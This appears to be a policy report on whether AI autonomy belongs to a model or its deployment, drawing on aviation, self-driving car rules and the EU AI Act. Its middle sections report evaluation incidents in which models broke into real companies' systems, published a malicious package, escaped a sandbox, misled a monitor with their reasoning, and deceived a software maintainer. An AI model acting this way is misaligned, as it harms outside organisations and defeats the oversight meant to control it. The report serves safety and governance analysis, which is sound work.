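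Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, a coding agent that could do a whole job alone is highly autonomous even while it waits for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which the agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", so the waiting agent has little autonomy by that definition.

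### The case for the deployment

The argument has three premises:

1. The same weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) can run at several levels.
2. What differs between those deployments is the permissions, the tools and the user's role.
3. A level describes how a system and its user share decisions.

The level is therefore a property of the deployment. In the login bug example, the same model worked at every level from 1A to 3B, depending on what the harness allowed and what the engineer did.

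Feng and colleagues work through a similar example, in which a frontier model that can operate a computer has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The user's role changes across the example, while the model, tools and request stay the same.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
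|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| L2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edits the plan, takes over at any point |
| L3: Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes |
| L4: Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | Approves or refuses, and can set the conditions for asking |
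| L5: Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations all day without supervision.

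Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't translate directly into EASA's because it allows the user to be another AI agent, whereas EASA's end user is a person. If no human takes part, a coding agent that collaborates closely with a lead agent could still be L2 on their scale, but EASA would put the whole arrangement at Level 3B.

Autonomy becomes harder to separate from capability when Feng and colleagues turn to measurement. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", an agent attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen score. If it falls short, a user gives it progressively more help, starting with simple approvals, and the amount of help it needs determines its level. If a developer swaps in a better model and changes nothing else, an agent that used to need advice may now pass alone, moving from L3 to L5 without anyone deciding to change its autonomy. The test reflects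 the design only if the harness forces the agent to stop and wait for its user.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, avoid this problem by reading the harness code instead of running the agent. They scored applications built on AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the agents interact, whether they consult a human and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

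Many of the scores come from particular settings. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only to decide when to finish, or never. Another determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which stops it from directly altering the host machine.

Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning the agents never consult the user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. This is a serious weakness because a regulator would particularly want to know what an agent can do.

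A score based only on harness code would stay the same if the developer replaced a weak model with a frontier one. That makes sense if autonomy means what the harness permits. But Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection can't capture behaviour that emerges only when an agent runs.

The argument so far covers only cases where the deployment changes and the model stays the same. It shows that the deployment affects the level, but not how using a different model in the same deployment would affect it.

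### Two scales at an oil company

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) of ExxonMobil compare AI agents to employees, who may be fully capable of doing a task alone and still need a manager's approval. The paper therefore rates each system twice.

| | Capability level: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy level: what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: Recognise patterns and return results when called | A1, "hands on": carry out the task, calling the agent when needed |
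| 2 | C2: Reason well enough to help people decide | A2, "instructions on": ask for advice, then decide and act |
| 3 | C3: Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | A3, "eyes on": supervise actions, which need approval, a way to reverse them or other mitigation |
| 4 | C4: Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4, "mind on": set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions |
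| 5 | C5: Run an operation, monitor it and adapt | A5, "mind off": set policies in advance |

Reviewers start with the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy they can allow. A C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider what harm the system could do, whether people can reverse its actions, and who is accountable, and they choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

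The company has applied the scales to two systems. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and runs jobs to fill the gaps. It is capable of C4, but the company deploys it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company runs it at A2, where it only gives advice, because engineers can't undo a bad decision about equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

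These cases show that reviewers can apply the scales, but Zheng and colleagues give no data on whether the lower permissions prevented any errors. Their ceiling is also hard to justify. They write that a less capable system might receive more freedom within a tight scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1, where a person calls it for every task. A spam filter, for example, only recognises patterns, yet it sorts mail all day without anyone calling it.

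The drilling-data system also suggests that capability depends on more than the model. Each of its specialised agents is C3 by itself, but the system reaches C4 because a supervising agent breaks a goal into parts and passes them to the others. A developer could therefore raise a system's capability by improving its harness, without retraining any model.

### The case for the model

To work for hours without help, an agent has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Much of that competence comes from training, so permission to work overnight doesn't enable a weak model to finish the job. Training also affects what a model does when its instructions don't cover a situation or its task turns out to be impossible. The model keeps these properties when it is moved to a new harness. Two deployments with identical permissions but different models can therefore differ in how much the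 system does by itself and how far it goes beyond its instructions.

Feng and colleagues say that earlier frameworks, including a 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues on levels of artificial general intelligence, link autonomy more closely to capability. They read those frameworks as suggesting that powerful capabilities matter mainly at the higher levels of autonomy, and reply that a capable model also makes a better assistant or collaborator. That seems right, but it shows only that capability doesn't determine the level of autonomy. A developer still needs a capable model before an unattended agent is of much use.

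Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a broader approach, which Fourie (2026) summarizes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. They describe a system by its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality, and argue that different combinations need different governance and oversight. A frontier model keeps much of its generality in any harness. If its user approves every step, the system may have little autonomy but still rate high on the other three characteristics. Much of what worries people about a powerful model may therefore come from properties of its weights other than autonomy.

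The case for treating autonomy as a property of the model relies on the claim that a model carries stable tendencies from one harness to the next. This is the most doubtful step, because a model's behaviour might depend too heavily on its prompt and surroundings for such tendencies to exist. The 2026 incidents and the experiments that followed provide some evidence on this.

### What the setup allowed in the 2026 incidents

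All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts falsely stated that there was no internet access and did not identify which systems were part of the exercise. The models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products.

| Model | What went wrong in the setup | What the model did |
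|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials inside the exercise gave access to the real internet | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real, then downloaded and modified its user records |
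| Internal research model | The exercise shut down the target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Tried repeatedly to give up, but also broke into an outside organisation's machine |

No person intervened during these runs, which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Under EASA's definitions, each run would therefore be Level 3B, regardless of which model was used.

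The case for blaming the setup is strong. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July before it found the fourth case, called the first three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

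Later experiments showed that the setup could strongly affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edited the information given to the model and let it continue. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was a genuine, long-established business made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero.

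The internal research model also behaved differently when the researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit and clear permission to use it are both part of the deployment, and in these replays they were enough to stop the attack.

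### What the model contributed

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the July verdict. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It also says its July account relied too heavily on Claude's own statements to describe what Claude believed.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident without the surrounding context and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't when that would have meant stopping.

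In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the internal research model, which stopped by itself after recognising a real company. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The researchers then kept the scenario fixed and varied the model. In one simulation, which reproduced the capture-the-flag exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model was given ordinary coding tasks that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

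| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These differences are too large for the harness to explain. A single tendency to overstep doesn't explain them either, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

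The absolute rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to elicit bad behaviour, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The comparison between models is more informative, although Anthropic cautions against relying on their exact order.

In a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get the reward) attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario was the same, so the additional training is the likely cause of the difference.

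Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training. It doubted their quality at the time, and its employees found the model much more usable without them. It now considers the decision a mistake. That decision affected every customer who used Mythos 5, whatever permissions they set.

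Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The experiments still make it hard to argue that models have no tendencies of their own. They also show that those tendencies depend on the situation, since Opus 4.7 usually continued its attack but stopped completely when an operator told it to.

### When a model weakens the limits around it

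The case for the deployment assumes that the deployer sets the permissions and the model works within them. Three findings cast doubt on that.

An instruction can lose its effect as a run continues. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An engineer who tells an agent at the start of a long job to leave the database alone can't be sure that the agent will be as likely to follow that instruction hours later.

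A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's offline monitors, which reviews an agent's activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

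In the most serious example, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face's live systems. Unlike Claude, which had used a path that somebody left open, these models created their own. A capable enough model can therefore change the permissions it actually has, and a deployer who records only the intended permissions will have an inaccurate record of the deployment.

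A model can also exceed its permissions without a failure of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions. Fourie recounts that it created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, deception that its internet access did not authorise.

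### How EASA combines the two views

EASA assigns AI levels to AI-based systems, not to individual models. A system may contain several models along with conventional software. A neural network that finds runways has no AI level until a developer builds it into a system that a pilot uses.

Classification begins with the deployment, because the developer starts from the concept of operations. EASA's highest-capability rule then sets the level. This second step resembles the view that autonomy is a property of the model, because the level describes a lasting property of the product rather than what happens on a particular flight.

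EASA uses "capability" narrowly, though, to mean what the system offers its end user rather than everything the model inside it could do. A strict harness could therefore keep the login-bug summariser at Level 1A even if its model were capable of more. EASA's wording also ties the levels mostly to interaction. It says the level reflects the highest capability the system offers in terms of interaction with the end user, and mentions autonomy only for Level 3B, which has no end user.

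This combination works in aviation because the approval covers a system with a declared use. If a frontier developer applied the highest-capability rule to the model itself, it would have to consider every harness a customer might build, and nearly every frontier model would be classified as Level 3B.

Feng and colleagues propose an approach for agents that is closer to EASA's. A third party would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would have to present evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. Adding a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, because the agent would face new situations in which it might need approval. The certificate would be more specific than a rating for the model, but developers who change their tools every week would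 have to keep renewing it, even if minor changes went through a faster review.

### Capability, permission and autonomy exercised

Giving three quantities separate names removes much of the confusion. Capability is what a system can do when it has suitable tools and nobody limits it. Permission is what the people responsible for a deployment allow it to do without asking. Autonomy exercised is what it does in a given run without human involvement.

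Capability, permission and exercised autonomy each need a different kind of evidence. METR's time horizons measure an aspect of capability. Inspecting the harness code, as Cihon and colleagues do, gives evidence about permission. Logs show how much autonomy an agent exercised, for example how many actions it took between human decisions.

ExxonMobil's drilling-data system can illustrate how capability, permission and exercised autonomy differ. Its capability is C4, since it could pursue the goal of finding and fixing gaps without supervision of each step. Its permission is A3, so it may run repair jobs under supervision. Suppose that for one week wary engineers only ask it where the gaps are and what would fix them, and run every repair themselves. The autonomy exercised that week matches A2. A single rating of 4, 3 or 2 would therefore leave out important information.

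In that example, the system does less than its permission allows. Opus 4.7 did more than anyone intended:

| | Drilling-data system (in the imagined week) | Opus 4.7 in the security test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Find and repair gaps from a general goal | Break into a live web application |
| Permission | Run repairs under supervision | Attack the fictional target, as intended. In practice, nothing blocked the rest of the internet |
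| Autonomy exercised | Recommend repairs | Attack a real company with nobody involved |

The intended limits on Opus 4.7's permission differed from the enforced ones. In a well-run deployment they would match, and a safety assessment should check whether they do. If an agent exceeds only the intended limits, enforcement is missing. Enforcement is too weak for the agent's capability if the agent also gets past the enforced limits, as OpenAI's models did.

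Researchers cannot observe a model's tendency to overstep directly, but they can infer it by keeping the task and permissions fixed, running several models many times and comparing the autonomy they exercise. Anthropic's simulations did roughly this. The result describes the model, but only in the kinds of situation the researchers tried. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it learned how Mythos 5 would behave in one only after the incidents.

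### Open weights

A developer that keeps its weights private and offers the model as an online service retains some control over deployments. It can run safeguards on its own servers, restrict certain uses and cut off a customer. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model in their own harness, and the developer may never learn of the deployment.

The developer then has no control over permission. It can publish a harness with safe settings, and many people will probably keep them, but someone who wants an unattended agent with full access to a machine only has to change a few settings. In Cihon and colleagues' small sample, most applications left AutoGen's defaults in place, but one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that kept an agent's code inside a protected container.

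A model's weights don't include the safeguards that run outside it. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped the three main incidents. The models in those tests ran without the classifiers because the company was measuring what the models could do. Anyone who downloads open weights can run a model without such classifiers all the time.

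The model's capability and the tendencies it acquired in training stay with it across deployments. A developer can measure these before release, preferably in the strongest harness it can build, since a weak one would understate what users will achieve. But further training can change the model's behavior substantially. Additional training turned Opus 4.8 from a model that never carried out the attack on the simulated Hugging Face into one that often did. If the weights are open, someone outside the company could do the same, and the developer's measurements would no longer describe the model people were using.

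## What happened when other fields regulated by level of autonomy?

Regulators of self-driving cars have tied legal duties to levels of automation. In California, a company needs a permit to run a car that drives itself and must report on how the car performs. Neither duty applies if a human driver supervises the software. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving has remained in the supervised category for years.

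### The six levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. The 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving features by who performs the "dynamic driving task" (steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it) and who takes over when the system can't continue.

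| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at once when necessary | Highway driving assistance |
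| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May stop supervising, but must respond to a request to take over | Driving in freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing | Automated valet parking |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing | Any road trip, door to door |

The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify it, because the level records the roles the manufacturer designed the feature for. If the user of a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system is still Level 3 and the user is still supposed to take over. EASA's definitions are a little stricter, since they depend on what the user is able to do, but neither scheme changes a level because of what users actually do.

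Design intent can also count against a manufacturer. A company testing a Level 4 design usually puts a test driver behind the wheel, but SAE International says the driver's presence does not make the car Level 2.

The SAE level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a car park. EASA would give the whole system the higher level. SAE International warns against reading the numbers as a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much more capable technology.

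### How the levels became a legal test

J3016 imposes no requirements, although one of its stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide what a rule should cover. The US Department of Transportation adopted its definitions in a September 2016 policy. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers would determine their own level, and the federal road safety agency would review it and tell them if it disagreed. Chinese authorities issue permits by level. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's Chinese group received a Level 3 test permit in Hefei.

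California's own definition counts a vehicle as autonomous if its technology can handle the driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". The definition doesn't mention levels, but in practice it excludes Level 2 vehicles from the rules. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, explains that a company needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate an autonomous vehicle on public roads, and then a permit from the commission to carry passengers.

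### Tesla and the California rules

The DMV originally left Full Self-Driving outside its rules because the software still required a human driver. In January 2022 it told a state senator, Lena Gonzalez, that it was reconsidering. According to Business Insider, the DMV's reasons included recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations.

The DMV's decision mattered in large part because it affected what Tesla had to disclose. If the DMV deemed the cars autonomous, Tesla would have to report every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The state publishes those reports, along with data on how often people or systems disengage the self-driving software.

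Tesla answered that its features "require a fully attentive driver". Bryant Walker Smith, an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School, thought the testing rules should apply to Teslas using the software. InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV* reports that Tesla demonstrated the system to the department and complained that outside experts, including Smith, were biased.

Both sides could find support in the legal definition. Tesla could argue that software which needs a person to catch its mistakes isn't capable of driving without monitoring. But nearly every driverless prototype needs such a person, and the state has testing rules precisely because prototypes make mistakes. SAE International's treatment of test drivers partly favours the critics, because a Level 4 design is still Level 4 when supervised, but SAE leaves the manufacturer to say what the design is.

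Tesla had advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which sounds like a design intent well above Level 2. The California DMV treated the sentence as false advertising, not as evidence that the car belonged at a higher level. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, in December 2025 it adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla then changed its marketing and avoided a suspension. The department wrote in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, from February 2026, that the cars "cannot now, operate as autonomous vehicles".

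The DMV therefore corrected the product's name but did not change its classification. It is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. In Europe, Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

Tesla carries paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area under what a state commission official named Tsen called the same type of permit that a limousine company gets. Electrek (2026) reported that she told a hearing that Tesla's system is Level 2 and that the person in the driver's seat "is the driver", not a safety driver. Waymo and Zoox, which run autonomous taxis, must report the location of each trip, the miles they drive and each time a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help. Tesla reports none of this to the commission, according to EVXL's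 *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

Tesla wants to keep it that way. It told the commission that Level 2 systems reduce collisions, that many other carmakers sell them, and that drivers anywhere in the country may use them "without restriction or permitting". It also called quarterly reporting for Level 2 taxi services "burdensome". Waymo has pushed for more transparency, according to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025).

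The rules were still changing in 2026, but the main documents show no change for Level 2 taxis. In April, the DMV approved new regulations that strengthen its oversight of vehicles that count as autonomous. The commission's September proposal covers five topics, including airport access and how operators disclose the conditions their cars can handle, but it doesn't cover Level 2 taxis.

### What a developer gains by naming a supervisor

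The commission agrees with Tesla about the cars' level of autonomy, and a driver who is legally responsible for the car is a real safeguard. But software that needs constant supervision is probably more likely to make dangerous mistakes than software that doesn't, and the classification lets its developer report less about them. If Tesla improved the system until nobody had to watch it, the company would have to give the state more data.

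A developer can therefore reduce its duties by declaring that a human supervises the system, whether or not the human can do so well. The experiments on people monitoring reliable automation suggest that many can't. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, a 2021 Streetsblog USA opinion piece, calls this the "level two loophole", in which a company testing a more automated design can try to escape oversight by citing the person supervising the test car. A company selling a coding agent could try something similar by telling users in its terms of service to review every command.

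Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, proposes a fix on his blog, Safe Autonomy. He would create a category called Level 2+ for supervised cars that make turns at intersections, and regulate it like Level 3. An inspector can see whether a car turns at intersections, but mostly has to rely on the manufacturer's word for design intent. The category would also exclude cars that only keep their lane on a highway, which partly answers Tesla's point about ordinary cars.

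People who worked on J3016 dislike intermediate levels. "There are no in-betweens!" one of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine. That is right by definition, because a person either has to supervise or doesn't, but a regulator can still decide that some Level 2 cars need closer attention than others.

### The case against a single scale

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by an expert task force for the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful for designing systems.

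One objection was that a mission involves several functions at once, each of which may be at a different level of autonomy. A surveillance drone, for example, might follow its route automatically while an operator points the camera and a commander approves any new target area. The division of work also changes when the drone comes in to land, and the operator may take over the flying or hand over even more of it. A single level for the drone would hide these differences and changes. Parasuraman and colleagues' separate scales for sensing, analysing, deciding and acting would capture some of them, but the ratings would also need updating during the mission.

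The task force also thought levels led engineers to build the wrong things. Programme managers had treated terms for describing how people and machines interact as a series of development stages, and then worked on the computer functions that the next level seemed to require. The resulting systems performed badly in unexpected situations, and the military had to add staff to compensate.

In place of levels, the task force proposed examining each design from three angles. Designers would ask:

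- which tasks the computer performs for each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander
- how that division changes between the start and end of a mission
- what the design gives up, for example whether it performs very well in expected situations but adapts poorly to new ones

This is an expert panel's judgment, not the result of an experiment comparing programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. The panel was also advising on how to design and buy equipment, whereas a regulator must say which systems need a permit, and the three angles don't show where to draw that line. The objection about simultaneous functions still applies, though. A coding agent might edit files freely but ask before sending an email, and a single level would describe only one of those behaviours.

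J3016 partly answers the objection. It classifies each feature separately, so the level can change when the driver engages a different feature, but it allows only one level per feature.

Human-factors researchers complain that drivers don't understand SAE's terms. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a proposal from MIT's AgeLab, reports tests of how well consumers interpreted those terms and some plainer alternatives. It concludes that the public needs a separate scheme built around the driver's responsibilities. Misunderstanding matters most at Level 2, where safety depends on drivers knowing that they are still responsible for driving.

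### Why regulators keep using levels

The SAE interviewee conceded that J3016 is a convention and could have been different, but said people "couldn't even be having these arguments" without its language. In the California dispute, for example, Tesla, Waymo and the commission disagreed about what Level 2 taxis should have to report, but they all knew what Level 2 meant.

Lawmakers can also write levels directly into a rule. A rule such as "Level 3 and above need a permit" is short, and a company can usually tell before it builds a car whether the rule will apply. The kind of full analysis of each system's functions that the Defense Science Board wanted would describe the system better but make the legal outcome harder to predict. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. Its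 own method, however, rates AI agents on more than autonomy. It scores twelve dimensions of risk, including whether people can reverse an agent's actions, and a top score on any one puts the agent in the highest tier.

That combination seems about right for cars too. California's trouble came more from attaching nearly all the duties to one boundary between levels than from the levels themselves. The state could require crash and stoppage reports from Level 2 taxis without classifying them as autonomous.

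### Which of these faults EASA's scheme avoids

Developers have less to gain from a low level under EASA's system. An aircraft system needs approval whatever its AI level, so a company that gets its system reclassified from 2A to 1B avoids some objectives but remains regulated.

EASA's separate criterion for severity also helps. Under J3016, a system that parks cars at walking pace and one that drives at full speed on a motorway can both be Level 4. EASA would demand stricter evidence for the motorway system, even if it had a supervisor on paper.

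EASA also reviews the classification before approving the system, and expects the developer to choose the higher level when in doubt. J3016 has no such rule, and under the 2016 US policy the federal agency would only tell a manufacturer that it disagreed with the classification. How well EASA's approach prevents developers from choosing too low a level depends on how firmly it applies the rule. In the case study of Boeing's taxiing system, the preferred level was instead the one that fitted best overall.

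The two schemes share other weaknesses. EASA's classification starts from the developer's own account of how people will use the system, which a reviewer can check for consistency more easily than for truth. EASA also gives a system one permanent level, so the label hides moment-to-moment shifts of tasks between person and machine even more than an SAE level does. The concept of operations records how those shifts happen, but someone who sees only "Level 2B" won't learn it.

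EASA's final guidance also has a sharp boundary, since it covers Level 2B but stops before Level 3. A company whose operator watches twenty drones would have good reason to claim that the operator can intervene in every action of every drone, because that could keep the system within the guidance. EASA can reject the claim, but to do so with confidence, it would need to put an operator in front of twenty drones, make several go wrong at once, and see how many the operator catches.

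## What do today's rules for frontier models scale with?

The main laws on frontier models base a developer's duties on how much computing power was used to train the model. Three American states also consider the developer's revenue. Neither figure changes when a customer starts letting an agent run overnight without approving its commands. Companies' own safety frameworks base their requirements on what a model can do. Autonomy appears in most of these rules, but none of the laws uses it as the main trigger for a developer's duties.

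### Training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total.

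A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the presumption.

Developers usually know the figure early because they allocate computing capacity before training begins (*Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The provider must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it.

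Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing a systemic risk.

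The proxy gets worse over time, though. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk had assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or explore thresholds that take capabilities into account.

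The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force that month, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change Article 51 or Annex XIII, where the Act mentions autonomy.

### Autonomy and tools in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The list, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, has seven entries:

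- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to"
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

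Autonomy is a small part of this list, but the European Commission's guidance says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The annex gives them no weights or scores, so nobody can calculate the outcome in advance.

The wording about tools is awkward for a law that classifies models. A model has no tools until a harness supplies them, so the Commission would have to decide which harness to consider. The harness in the provider's own products would be an obvious choice, but a customer could later connect the same model to a payment system.

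The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Whether the rules for high-risk systems apply depends on the system's intended use, for example in employment or law enforcement. The 2026 amendments postponed those rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

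The same amendments make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would generally supervise both a frontier developer's own coding agent and the model inside it. If an unrelated company built a coding agent on the same model, a national authority would normally supervise that agent.

### How the Code of Practice treats autonomy

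Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with their duties on systemic risk. Its safety chapter divides possible sources of risk into three groups. The table lists the entries closest to autonomy.

| Group | Sources of risk related to autonomy |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading human oversight |
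| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools, level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems, number of users |

Autonomy appears in two of the Code's groups. The Code classes the ability to operate autonomously as a capability, and gives "degree of model autonomy" as an example of the level of human oversight. It therefore covers both what a model could do alone and what people let it do alone, and it treats the model's tendencies separately. The ExxonMobil researchers made a similar distinction between capability and permission for their agents.

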